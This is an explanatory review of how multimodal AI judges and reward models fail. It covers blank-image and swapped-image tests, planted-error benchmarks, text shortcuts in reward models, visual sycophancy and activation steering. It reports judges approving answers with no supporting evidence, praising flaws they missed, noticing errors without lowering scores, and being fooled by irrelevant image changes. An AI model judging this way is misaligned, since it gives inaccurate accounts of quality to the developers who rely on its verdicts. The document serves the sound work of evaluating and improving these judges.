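Zou and colleagues found many labelling errors and corrected them by hand before running their tests, but they don't say how many. In one example, the question is how many flags are visible. One answer is that there are too many to count, and the other is 27. The annotators preferred 27, but the picture clearly shows more. Evidently people can also be drawn to a specific but wrong answer, so it is risky to treat their preferences as an unbiased standard.

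The labels for informativeness come from GPT-4o, which is also one of the judges. Zou and colleagues compared its labels with those of human annotators on 100 pairs from each benchmark and found agreement of 91 and 94 percent. Random errors at this rate would tend to make the measured bias smaller, because they mix the two groups. It is harder to rule out that GPT-4o labels an answer informative because of some other quality, then chooses it as a judge for the same reason. This can't fully explain the bias, because LLaVA-1.6-34B had a slightly higher bias, at 60.2 points.

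### A small accuracy gap can hide many changed verdicts

The IRS compares two totals, so if the image corrects 100 verdicts and makes 90 others wrong, the score reflects only the difference of 10, even though the judge used the image 190 times.

Zou and colleagues' results suggest that the judges made some use of the image. It helped more on misleading pairs than on straightforward ones for every model and benchmark. Removing it raised informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points, and this rise equals the difference between the two gains. A judge could therefore use the image substantially even if the overall gain were small. For example, if the overall gain were 2 points on a benchmark where 32 percent of pairs are misleading, a difference of 18.6 points would mean that the image added about 15 points on misleading pairs and took away about 4 on straightforward ones.

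*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case with newer models. Eleven judges were given 84 correct and 96 wrong answers to questions about pictures, one at a time, and had to accept or reject each. They did this with the real picture and again with a blank one. The table shows the share of correct answers they accepted (TPR) and the share of wrong answers they rejected (TNR).

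| Judge | TPR, real picture | TNR, real picture | TPR, blank picture | TNR, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.9 | 40.6 | 52.4 | 52.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 92.9 | 17.7 | 42.9 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.6 | 43.8 | 15.5 | 86.5 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 66.7 | 40.6 | 75.0 | 29.2 |
| Average of all 11 | 74.1 | 42.6 | 45.7 | 59.9 |

These rates imply that GPT-5.4 mini's overall accuracy fell from 52.8 to 51.1 percent with the blank picture. But at least 81 of its 180 verdicts changed, since it accepted 157 answers with the real picture and only 76 with the blank one. An IRS of 1.7 would therefore wrongly suggest that it barely uses the picture.

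Single-answer scoring lets a judge reject an answer it can't check, which is sensible. In Zou and colleagues' pairwise test, the judge had to choose an answer even without the picture, so it had to rely mostly on the text. High accuracy there shows that many of the human preferences can be predicted from the text, but not what the judge would do if it had the picture.

GPT-5.4 mini is still not a good judge. Even with the real picture, it accepted 82 percent of the wrong answers, perhaps partly because it had written them itself. Gemini 3 Flash benefited much more from the picture, without which it could barely distinguish correct from wrong answers.

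For some judges, the picture mattered least when the answer came with a plausible explanation. In that case, InternVL3.5-8B accepted 95.2 percent of correct answers with either the real picture or a blank one, and rejected 10.4 percent of wrong answers with the real picture and 11.5 percent with the blank one. Gemma 3-27B did use the picture, rejecting 30.2 percent of wrong answers with the real one but only 11.5 percent with the blank one. Many of its approvals in the blank condition were unsupported, because nothing in its input could confirm the answer.

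A picture can also change verdicts when it should have no effect. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 judges to choose one of four labels for how literally or figuratively a sentence used a phrase such as "kicked the bucket". The instructions said to ignore any picture. Adding one changed about 20 percent of the labels on average, but agreement with human annotators stayed between 53.7 and 54.7 percent. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed fewer labels, 9 to 12 percent.

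When a judge in that experiment gave different labels for a picture of the literal meaning and a picture of the figurative one, only 37 percent of the differences went towards the meaning shown. A changed verdict therefore doesn't by itself show that a judge has understood the picture.

### Swapping and editing the picture

A more direct test for unsupported high scores is to keep the answer but show the judge an unrelated image. The score should then drop sharply. Lee, Park and Im (2026) ran this test in *MM-JudgeBias* on 26 judges that scored answers from 1 to 10, and repeated it with a plain black image.

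The measure, Bias-Deviation, is the fall in the score divided by the largest possible fall, averaged over all answers that originally scored above 1. A drop from 9 to 3 gives 6/8, or 0.75, and a rise counts as zero. Higher values are better because the judge no longer has grounds for a good score.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 |
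| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 0.556 | 0.905 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.622 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct | 0.082 | 0.208 |

At GPT-5.1's average rate, a score of 9 would fall only to about 7.5 with a black image and 6.6 with an unrelated one. A judge might treat a black image as a failed upload and score the answer leniently, but an unrelated image doesn't justify that leniency. Model size was again a poor guide, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reacted far more than the older 72-billion-parameter one.

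Khanbayov and Kurban counted changed verdicts instead of drops in score. Their four commercial judges changed 77 percent of verdicts when the picture was blank and 57 percent when it came from a different item. Four general open models changed 24 percent of verdicts with a blank picture and 41 percent with one from a different item. Khanbayov and Kurban's main objection to the image-removal test is their argument that a judge which reacts strongly to a missing picture and weakly to a wrong one is responding to the presence of a picture, not to its content.

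These results depend heavily on the study's design, as those for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show. In Khanbayov and Kurban's test, it changed 90 percent of its verdicts when a blank picture replaced the original and 33 percent when a mismatched one did. In Lee and colleagues' test, the mismatched picture had the larger effect. The choice of mismatched pictures may explain the difference, since Khanbayov and Kurban used a chart from another item, which might resemble the original, while Lee and colleagues used random, unrelated pictures. The two studies also measured different things, and a large drop in score doesn't always change a verdict from pass to fail.

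Khanbayov and Kurban's own test makes a targeted edit. Suppose a chain of reasoning says that the tallest bar in a chart is blue, when it is actually red. They recolour the bar so that the claim becomes true, and leave the text alone. A judge that uses the picture should change its verdict. Their Verdict Grounding Score is

VGS = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change after a harmless re-encoding of the picture.

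The subtraction removes verdicts that would have changed anyway. Gemini-3.5-Flash, tested in August 2026, had the highest average score, at 0.70. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 0.46, GPT-4o 0.43, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.20 and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision −0.01.

A high VGS is good evidence that the judge uses the relevant part of the picture, but a low one is ambiguous. The judge may have ignored the picture, missed the edit, or noticed the edit without changing its score enough to alter the verdict. On 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision always scored the correct reasoning above a version with a visual error, so it must have been using the original picture, yet its VGS on those questions was zero. Editing the picture lowered its average score from 8.2 to 6.5, but individual scores rarely crossed the pass mark. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore recommend always reporting VGS alongside a test of whether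 the judge, shown the unedited picture, detects an error planted in the reasoning.

### Text shortcuts in reward models

A multimodal reward model is a judge trained to supply the numerical reward in reinforcement learning. It usually learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, looked for shortcuts that need only the text. They trained reward models based on InternVL2-8B on three collections of ranked answers, then trained them again without the images. The table shows accuracy on new pairs from the same collection.

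| Pictures used | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training and testing | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| In training only | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| Not at all | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

A model that never saw the pictures reached 99.5 percent accuracy on POVID, a dataset meant to teach models to avoid false statements about pictures. POVID's creators made the bad answers by inserting false details into good ones, which apparently left recognisable patterns in the wording. Accuracy stayed high when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths of the good and bad answers, so length wasn't the main clue.

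The shortcuts worked poorly on other collections. The models trained with pictures averaged 91.4 percent accuracy on the collection they were trained on, but 68.1 percent on the other two. The model trained on POVID got 47.8 percent in one case, slightly worse than guessing.

To estimate how much of this was due to text, Li and colleagues used each text-only model to split the pairs from the other collections into those it got right and those it got wrong, then compared the ordinary model's accuracy on the two groups. The difference, which they call Shortcut-Failure Degradation, averaged 39.5 points and ranged from 14.2 to 57.5. Like informativeness bias, it measures how much worse a judge does when the text favors the wrong answer.

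Some of that difference would probably appear without any shortcut, because the two models started from the same weights and learned from the same pairs, so they are likely to find the same items difficult. Li and colleagues got better evidence by changing the training. They gave more weight to pairs that the text-only model got wrong, where the picture should matter most, and average accuracy on the other collections rose from 68.1 to 78.5 percent.

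## Whether the judge notices planted errors

A judge can look at a picture and still miss a mistake in the answer it is grading. Researchers test for this by adding one known error to a good output, having the judge grade both versions, and checking whether the score falls. They don't need to know the correct score for either version, only that the faulty one should score lower, so teams can also use this method to audit a judge on their own outputs.

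*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether text-only judges notice planted errors. GPT-4-Turbo wrote answers to 500 prompts and then added 22 kinds of errors to them, such as a changed date or a wrong formula. On average, five judges in wide use at the time missed the drop in quality in more than half of cases. They had trouble even with spelling and grammar mistakes.

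### How FOCUS works

Two of the same researchers extended the method to pictures in FOCUS, a benchmark released in April 2026 with the paper *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues). One half covers written answers to 600 questions about pictures, and the other covers pictures made from 750 written prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the good answers, and Gemini 3 Pro Image made the good pictures.

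Gemini also planted the faults. For a question about which fruits are on a table, the faulty answer lists raspberries instead of strawberries. A faulty description of a rainy street includes a red shopping bag that nobody in the picture is carrying. For the pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an editing instruction and Gemini 3 Pro Image carried it out, producing faults such as a misspelled shop sign or a shadow that points towards the light.

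People then reviewed every case and threw out faults that were too obvious or made no sense, so the results concern subtle faults. They kept edits that turned out to be harmless, such as paraphrases, as a separate category. The final set has 1,253 faulty answers, 1,844 faulty pictures and 992 harmless edits. By the paper's count, there are 40 kinds of edit, 39 of them faults.

A few of the faults are debatable. One kind replaces "orange tabby cat" with "feline", which is vaguer but still true, so a judge using a five-point scale could reasonably give the same score. But vague wording and omitted details make up only 131 of the 1,253 faulty answers, too few to explain most of the misses.

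### Miss rates by format

Khan and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B at their highest reasoning settings. The ranges below run from the best to the worst combination of judge and prompt.

| Format | What counts as a miss | Faults missed in text answers | Faults missed in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer scoring | The score doesn't change | 25–48% | 32–56% |
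| Reference-guided scoring | The faulty version gets full marks | 15–22% | 22–30% |
| Pairwise comparison | The judge doesn't pick the good version | 12–23% | 18–36% |

Single-answer scoring, the most common format in practice, did worst at noticing planted errors. Pairwise comparison did best when the prompt listed specific qualities to compare. With a plain prompt, pairwise comparison missed 32 to 36 percent of the faults in pictures, more than reference-guided scoring did. In the 2024 study of text-only judges, reference-guided scoring had done best.

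The formats are hard to compare because they use three different definitions of a miss. A judge that gave every answer 4 out of 5 would count as missing every fault in single-answer scoring and none in reference-guided scoring.

Pairwise comparison also helps the judge more here than it often would in ordinary use, because the two versions differ only at the planted error, and comparing them shows where it is. When the answers come from two different systems, the judge has to work out which of their many differences matter.

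Reference-guided scoring has the same advantage, and Khan and colleagues tried to remove it by generating new references. On text answers, Gemini's miss rate rose from 15.1 to 18.8 percent and Qwen's from 21.8 to 23.1. On pictures, Gemini's fell from 21.7 to 16.5 percent and Qwen's from 27.8 to 17.3. Khan and colleagues think judges benefit from a reference picture that is correct but looks different. But a second picture of the same scene will also differ from the faulty one in dozens of harmless ways. A judge might withhold full marks because of any of these, and so seem to catch more faults without noticing them.

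Some faults are much harder to catch than others. In single-answer scoring of text, judges most often missed wrong visual details, such as an object's colour or position, and errors of meaning, such as calling a kimono a sari. In pictures, the hardest faults were violations of physics or common sense, such as ice that hasn't melted when the prompt says it should have. These pictures can look flawless until someone thinks about what they show. Judges did best with incoherent scenes, such as photorealistic people in a flat cartoon, because the clash is obvious.

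### Harmless edits as a control

A changed score is good evidence that a judge noticed a fault only if the judge's scores stay the same when an edit adds no fault. FOCUS includes the harmless edits to check this. The table shows how often single-answer scores for text changed after each kind of edit. "Axes" means the judge also gave separate scores for qualities such as clarity and completeness.

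| Judge | Plain prompt, fault | Plain prompt, harmless edit | Axes, fault | Axes, harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.7% | 56.6% | 72.2% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 52.2% | 71.8% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.4% | 56.9% | 75.4% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.4% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 57.5% |

Harmless edits changed the score at least half the time for every judge. Claude Opus 4.6 with axes missed only 24.6 percent of faults by the benchmark's main measure, the joint best result for single-answer scoring. But its scores changed after 75.4 percent of faults and 73.7 percent of harmless edits, so most of its apparent detections could be noise.

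A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the judge notices a share d of the faults, and the rest of the time changes its score as often as it does after a harmless edit. If f is the share of scores that change after a fault and h the share that change after a harmless edit, then f = d + (1 − d)h, which gives

d = (f − h) / (1 − h) = (0.754 − 0.737) / (1 − 0.737) ≈ 0.06.

Under this model, Claude noticed about 6 percent of the faults, compared with the 75 percent implied by the miss rate. The estimate is rough because, with 473 harmless edits, the 1.7-point gap has a margin of error of about 5 points. The same calculation gives about 26 percent for Gemini with the plain prompt.

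The model's estimate of 6 percent may be too low, because Khan and colleagues count any change in the score, up or down. If faults nearly always lowered the score Claude gave, while harmless edits raised it as often as they lowered it, Claude noticed far more than 6 percent of the faults. Some of the harmless edits also began as attempted faults, and a strict judge might reasonably object to a few of them. Reporting how often the score fell after each kind of edit would largely settle whether the estimate is too low.

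The judges distinguished faults from harmless edits better on pictures. For every judge and prompt, faults changed the score more often than harmless edits did, by 5 to 14 points.

The control also casts doubt on the results for the other two formats. In reference-guided scoring of text, judges withheld full marks from 78 to 85 percent of the faulty answers and from 74 to 83 percent of the harmlessly edited ones, so they may have been penalising any departure from the reference.

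In pairwise comparison, the harmless edit left the verdict unaffected in only 12 to 23 percent of text pairs. Khan and colleagues suggest that a judge forced to choose will prefer one version even when both are equally good, but their prompts allowed ties. With the plain prompt, harmless edits affected Claude's verdict more often than real faults did (87 percent of the time versus 77 percent).

How serious this problem is depends on which version the judges preferred. If they were equally likely to favour the original and the edited version, their success on the faulty pairs still shows that they noticed errors. If they favoured the original, as a literal reading of the paper's measure implies, part of that success may come from recognising which version had been edited. Pairwise comparison may well be the best of the three formats, but the miss rates alone don't show that it is.

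### Comparing the judges

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest miss rate in seven of the eight pairwise settings, but it had also written the good answers and the planted faults. The good answers therefore match its own interpretation of each picture, which makes departures from them easier for it to detect. If another judge can't tell whether the berries in a picture are strawberries or raspberries, it has no basis for choosing Gemini's version. Human review removes outright mistakes from the good answers but not this advantage. Gemini led Qwen by only 0.3 to 2.8 points on text pairs, so a small advantage of this kind would be enough to produce that lead.

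Accounting for harmless edits also changes how the judges rank. In single-answer scoring of pictures, Qwen missed the most faults with three of the four prompts, but with all four it had the widest gap between its responses to faults and to harmless edits. Its scores may simply change less often, which looks like a failure to notice faults if only the miss rate is reported.

### Axes, rubrics and more reasoning

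Naming axes lowered the miss rate in single-answer scoring for all four judges. GPT-5.4's miss rate fell from 44.1 to 28.2 percent on text answers and from 53.6 to 34.0 percent on pictures.

Much of this improvement probably comes from how missed faults are counted. With axes, a fault counts as missed only if the scores on all the relevant axes stay the same, so every extra score is another chance for a random change. If three scores each have an independent 30 percent chance of changing at random, at least one of them changes 66 percent of the time. The earlier table fits this explanation. When GPT-5.4 used axes, its scores changed more often by 16 percentage points for faults and 19 for harmless edits. Khan and colleagues also suspect that axes make judges too sensitive to harmless differences. Their data give little reason to think that axes help a judge tell faults from harmless edits.

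Generic rubrics, which describe what each score from 1 to 5 means, often didn't help even by the benchmark's own measure. They raised every judge's miss rate on text answers, by 6 points for Claude and by less than 1 for GPT-5.4 and Qwen. The effect on pictures was mixed. One likely reason is that the descriptions are broad. Under the rubric for pictures, an image with "only minor issues" gets a 4, and it can gain one more minor issue and still fit that description. Generic rubrics also don't specify which details the judge should check.

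Evidence from medicine supports this explanation. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted 13 kinds of error in medical answers written by OpenAI's o3, then graded both versions with the rubrics from three medical benchmarks. A tie was the most common result on all three. On HealthBench, where clinicians wrote the rubrics, the original won 59.9 percent of the time, counting a tie as half a win, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the errors and judged, in about 80 percent of their assessments, that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

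Criteria written for each question did better than generic ones, at 61 percent against 54 percent. In a separate test, Farrow and colleagues used rubrics that checked many specific facts. When they removed those criteria, ties on the hardest errors rose from 3.6 to 39 percent. A rubric seems to help mainly when it includes the fact that is wrong, but its writer often can't predict which fact that will be.

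Telling the judge what kinds of error to expect can also cause false positives. With a criterion about fabricated evidence, the judge flagged 90.6 percent of the invented studies and statistics, but it frequently flagged real ones too, especially studies published after its training data ended.

More reasoning didn't reliably help judges notice planted errors. Khan and colleagues reran their best single-answer and pairwise prompts at low, medium and high reasoning settings. In single-answer scoring, more reasoning reduced misses on text, but the medium setting did best on pictures. In pairwise comparison, more reasoning generally made the results worse. Nobody knows why, because the models' reasoning wasn't available to inspect. The way misses are measured may partly explain the results. If longer reasoning makes a judge's scores steadier, fewer of them will change by chance and its miss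 rate will rise. In some misses, the judge mentioned the fault in its rationale but didn't change the score.

### Charts, video and simulated worlds

Results from other fields depend heavily on the judge and the kind of fault. In *ChartJudgeBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 26 models compared 1,003 pairs of charts, each with one planted flaw. A model got credit only if it chose the better chart in both orders, so guessing would succeed about 25 percent of the time.

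| Judge | Better chart chosen in both orders |
|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.6% |
| Average of all 26 | 35.3% |

Some of the weaker models hardly compared the charts. DeepSeek-VL chose the first chart 99.9 percent of the time and so scored 0.2 percent. Altered colours were the easiest flaw to spot, while changes to the axis scale and the chart's proportions were the hardest. Wu and colleagues used Gemini-3-Pro to plant the flaws, and the best judge came from the same model family, as in FOCUS.

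Judges can be very good at catching gross faults. In *VibeVideoBench*, Diao, Xu and colleagues (2026) damaged videos made by AI agents and had one of their judge panels, which used proprietary models, grade 15 videos for each kind of damage. The panel reported black frames, heavy blur, a frozen picture and a grey box over the centre every time, and took 1.5 to 1.9 points off the relevant five-point score.

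The panel had more trouble noticing errors in the sound. It noticed a silent stretch in 7 of the 15 videos, and it never noticed when the sound lagged by half a second or a second and a half. In its reports, the panel often praised the synchronisation of the lagging videos, which is a clear case of approval without evidence.

Diao and colleagues used a clean re-encoding of each video as the control. The re-encoding scored 0.12 points higher than the original, so they treat differences of 0.1 to 0.2 between single videos as noise. The penalties for damaged pictures are about ten times as large, which makes these detections much more convincing than most of those in FOCUS.

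A recent judge can miss a visible error when spotting it requires some understanding of physical space. *VideoRSI* (2026) planted 30 geometric errors, such as objects passing through each other, in programs that generate video. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, caught 2 to 4 of them, depending on how many frames it saw, while automatic checks run on the programs caught 28. In another error, which was not planted, a falling cup went through the one beside it. The frames showed this clearly, but the judge reported no error in any of its three attempts.

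A judge can also pass a harmless-edit test by giving nearly every input the same verdict. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, argue that a verdict should change when the outcome changes and stay the same when only the presentation does. They showed judges an agent's moves in a simple grid world and asked whether it had completed its task. GPT-5.4 gave the same verdicts whether the frames arrived as one combined image or separately, but only because it rejected nearly everything. It accepted just 6 percent of the successful runs. When Qwen3-32B was shown the combined image, it accepted every successful run and every matching failed run.

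Zhao and colleagues asked the judge to name the fault in answers for blind and partially sighted people. This method avoids much of this problem, because the judge gets no credit for a random change in the score.

Researchers can also plant something that should not affect the score and see whether the score rises. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025) did this with eight changes to images, including added text and altered brightness. The changes raised scores in more than one grading format without improving the content. Warning the judges in the prompt only partly helped.

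## Faults the judge recognises but does not mark down

Some of the misses in FOCUS happened after the judge had already found a fault. Khan and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash check whether each rationale from their Gemini judge identified an error. Some did, although the score hadn't changed, more often in single-answer scoring than in pairwise comparison. But counting these cases as detections improved the results only slightly, so most of the missed faults don't appear in the rationale either.

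Even that slight improvement may be overstated, because Gemini-2.5-Flash checked for any error, not specifically the planted one. The check also covered only one judge.

### A "Major Error" and 11 marks out of 14

Maths marking provides clearer examples. In *RealMath-Eval*, four judges marked 224 exam answers by high-school students, reasoning before scoring. One student wrote 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini 3 Pro labelled this a "Major Error" but gave 11 marks out of 14, because the later steps followed sensibly from the wrong function. The expert gave 2. On another answer, Gemini identified an incomplete proof and a mistake in a sum, but gave 10 marks where the expert gave 5.

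The prompt seems to rule out a mark of 11, though the mark isn't absurd in itself, since many examiners give credit for correct work that follows an early slip. The marks in the reference answer were cumulative, and a student earned each total only if every step up to that point was correct. Gemini found the fault but applied a more generous rule than the one it had been given.

Gemini's score differed from the expert's by at least two marks on 64 answers. In 26 of these, the disagreement was about how serious an error was. Another 20 involved gaps in the logic, some of which Gemini had overlooked, and 18 involved missing steps or poor presentation. The prompt partly explains the last group, since it instructed judges to focus on understanding rather than formatting.

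The marking scheme was clear enough for people to apply. When a second person re-marked 50 of the answers, no score differed from the first by two marks or more. Showing Gemini two marked answers to the same problem only reduced its share of errors this large from 28.7 to 26.0 percent. It did much better on solutions written by language models, with a share of 12.8 percent, and marking these is probably closer to how developers normally use judges.

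A numerical scale may make it easier for a judge to name a fault without penalising it. Zhang and colleagues found that in seven of eight settings, true-or-false verdicts matched the judge's critique more often than ratings from 0 to 10 did. A judge using the scale can describe a serious fault and take off one point, but a judge answering true or false has to decide whether the answer meets the criterion. Part of the difference may come from how the matches were checked, since it is harder to tell whether a critique supports a 6 than whether it supports a "false".

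### Following a blank picture through the model

To study what a model's text leaves out, Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, used the probabilities that a model assigns to possible outputs. They asked nine open VLMs 1,000 questions each about pictures, then asked again with a solid black image in place of each picture. They checked three stages:

1. **Does the model register the black image?** Hong and Quan took statements such as "The image is completely black" and calculated S, the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). The Latent Anomaly Detection score (LAD) is the largest value of S(black) − S(real) among the statements. A score above 1.5 counts as registering the change.
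2. **Does the change affect the output?** The Visual Necessity Score (VNS) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with the real picture and with the black one. This is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Hong and Quan averaged it over the 30 percent of positions that differed most, and set the cut-off at 1.0.
3. **Does the model answer anyway?** Another model reads the reply and decides whether it gives an answer or refuses. The Competition Score measures how much more probable the reply was than a refusal statement, but it doesn't affect the classification.

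The results fall into four types.

| Type | Registers the black image | Output changes | Reply | Share of 9,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | No | Not considered | Not considered | 5.6% |
| Language shortcut | Yes | No | Not considered | 18.6% |
| Visual sycophancy | Yes | Yes | Answers | 28.1% |
| Robust refusal | Yes | Yes | Refuses | 47.8% |

Visual sycophancy most resembles a judge that notices a fault and doesn't mark it down. The name is a little misleading, because no user pressures the model. Hong and Quan say they don't mean that the model seeks approval.

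Earlier versions of the paper reported visual sycophancy at 75.9 percent and refusals at zero. Hong and Quan have withdrawn those figures. They had classified a case as sycophantic whenever the Competition Score was positive, but a model's own reply is nearly always more probable than a fixed sentence written by someone else. The score was positive in 6,827 of the 6,828 cases that passed the first two stages, including thousands in which the model had refused to answer.

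The corrected figure also needs care, because "registers" is a weaker claim than it sounds. A LAD of 1.5 means that a statement became about 4.5 times more probable per token, or about 1,800 times more probable if it has five tokens. A five-token statement that started at one in a billion would still have a probability below one in half a million. The results also depend on the cut-off for the second stage, since raising it from 0.5 to 2.0 lowers the share of visual sycophancy from 35.8 to 14.7 percent.

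Two people also read a sample of the replies. In 20 of the 25 that counted as visual sycophancy, they agreed that nothing hinted at a blank image. If judges behave similarly, people who read their rationales will miss many faults that had some effect inside the model.

### Whether larger models answer blank pictures more often

Hong and Quan's figures support only part of their conclusion that larger models of the same generation make up answers more often, while a newer generation mostly refuses.

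| Model | Answers despite the black image | Visual sycophancy | Robust refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8% | 25.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4% | 40.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 45.8% | 34.3% | 44.5% |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 76.4% | 48.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.7% | 3.9% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 0.9% | 98.0% |

The larger Llama model made up far more answers than the smaller one. But Qwen2.5-VL-72B made up fewer than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, even though its share of visual sycophancy rose. Its output depended more on the picture, so cases that would have counted as language shortcuts fell into the other two types instead. In the Qwen3-VL family, the larger model did better in every column.

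Hong and Quan also ran the 72B and 90B models in a compressed 4-bit form and the smaller ones at higher precision, so compression could explain some of the differences between them. Model family seems to matter more than size. Pixtral-12B showed visual sycophancy in 71.8 percent of cases, more than any other model they tested.

All of these models were answering questions, so applying the results to judges is an inference. A black rectangle is also much easier to notice than a raspberry in place of a strawberry. To test judges, researchers could plant an error in an answer, then check whether "this answer contains a mistake" becomes more probable, whether the probabilities of the possible scores shift, and whether the score itself falls. The probabilities could shift without changing the score. For example, if the error lowers the probability of a 9 from 90 to 60 percent and raises that of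 an 8 from 10 to 40 percent, a judge that always outputs the most probable score will still give a 9.

### Changing scores from inside the judge

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does look inside judges, but it studies a different problem, the effect of cues that shouldn't change a score. One such cue is a note that 87 percent of reviewers found an answer unhelpful. Seven judges scored answers to 4,500 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, with and without such cues.

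Xu and colleagues also recorded the activations (the lists of numbers each layer computes) of three open judges, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. They took pairs in which the cue had clearly moved the score and subtracted the plain version's activations from those of the version with the cue. The typical difference gives a direction, v, for that kind of bias. They also trained classifiers to separate the two versions, which gave a broadly similar direction.

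They then changed the activations at one layer, h, while the judge was scoring:

h′ = h + αv

With a positive α, the judge scored a plain answer as if the cue were there, and with a negative α, it scored an answer with the cue almost as if the cue were absent. Random directions of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different kind of cue had an effect in between, so the biases seem to be only partly shared.

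The same directions can help predict which scores a cue will lower. A simple predictor for Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.82 on three benchmarks that Xu and colleagues hadn't used to build it. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random affected case above a random unaffected one, so guessing gives 0.5. A language model that read only the text reached 0.63. The predictor needs access to the judge's activations, which users of commercial models generally don't have.

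The main limitation for understanding leniency is that the steering experiments used cues that lower scores. Across the seven judges, negative cues lowered scores by 0.36 to 0.94 points on average, while positive cues raised them by only 0.02 to 0.24, even with two positive cues that backfired left out. Only a claim that the answer had been "carefully revised" clearly raised scores, by about 0.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Xu and colleagues have therefore explained undeserved low scores better than undeserved high ones.

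They also do not claim that a judge normally relies on the directions they found, only that changing the activations along those directions is enough to change its scores. A more direct test of leniency would compare the judge's activations for a good answer and a faulty one that received the same score. If the fault is clearly detectable in the activations, the problem lies in how the judge turns what it has detected into a score.

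### Detailed critiques and shared blind spots

A judge may also have the knowledge to find a fault but not use it. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes a pitch deck for a company selling after-school tutoring in China, a business the government had banned in 2021. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9 out of 10 and praised its formatting, and Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3 and praised its professional tone, but neither rationale mentioned the ban.

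Song and colleagues then told the judges to write down relevant knowledge, consider their likely biases and draw up their own rubric before scoring. Claude now mentioned the ban, which its earlier critique had missed, along with some inconsistent financial figures, and lowered its score to 6.5. Gemini also mentioned the policy constraints this time, but it praised the company for turning them into an advantage and kept its score at 9.9.

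Evaluation Illusion is one study's name for the general pattern in which judges write sophisticated critiques while their scores follow surface features such as fluency and formatting. In the study's main experiment, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 graded the output of 32 models on 100 writing tasks at 11 temperature settings, for 105,600 evaluations in all. The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. On individual pieces of writing, the correlation between their scores was only 0.72, and a stricter measure, which also drops when one judge scores consistently higher than another, was 0.67.

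These figures are a good reason not to rely on a single score, but they are weak evidence of an illusion. Averaging over 100 tasks removes most random disagreement. If two judges' scores for a piece differ by random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the noise in their averages is only 0.1 points. The models' average scores ranged from 1.2 to 7.8, so the rankings would agree almost perfectly even if the judges were careful but imprecise.

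Song and colleagues' other main argument is that agreement fell when the judges had to use their knowledge, which they take as a sign that the original agreement was shallow. For DeepSeek-R1's writing, the correlation dropped from 0.64 to 0.43. But each judge was also writing its own rubric in that test, and judges that measure different things will agree less. When all three judges wrote their own criteria under the same five headings, the correlation was 0.54 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.70 for Qwen3-235B, fairly close to the 0.64 and 0.67 under the ordinary rubric.

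Agreement rose in education and academic writing, where professional standards are clearer, so the knowledge step seems to do more than add noise. But Song and colleagues had no human scores, so they can't say which method was more accurate. The pitch deck shows that polished writing can hide a fatal flaw from two strong judges. Researchers could measure how often this happens by planting errors, or by changing the polish while keeping the content the same.

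### Why judges might be lenient

The most popular explanation is that training on human ratings teaches models to approve of things. Shah and colleagues suggested this for their portrait judges, but it remains a conjecture where judges are concerned. A direct test would have the same model grade the same faulty outputs before and after that training.

Hong and Quan suggest that changes in later training explain why Qwen3-VL refuses so often, but they can't separate the effect of that training from other changes between generations. One of their failed experiments may be more informative. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer replies it had given with the real picture over those it had given with a black one. The share of black images for which it made up answers then rose from 45.8 to 99.7 percent.

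The faulty early definition of visual sycophancy probably contributed, because Hong and Quan used it to choose the training pairs. On their main set of questions, about 65 percent of the replies it flagged for this model were actually refusals. If the training pairs were similar, Hong and Quan were mostly teaching the model not to refuse. This would show that preference training can almost eliminate refusals when it rewards the wrong replies, but not that ordinary human ratings have the same effect or make judges lenient.

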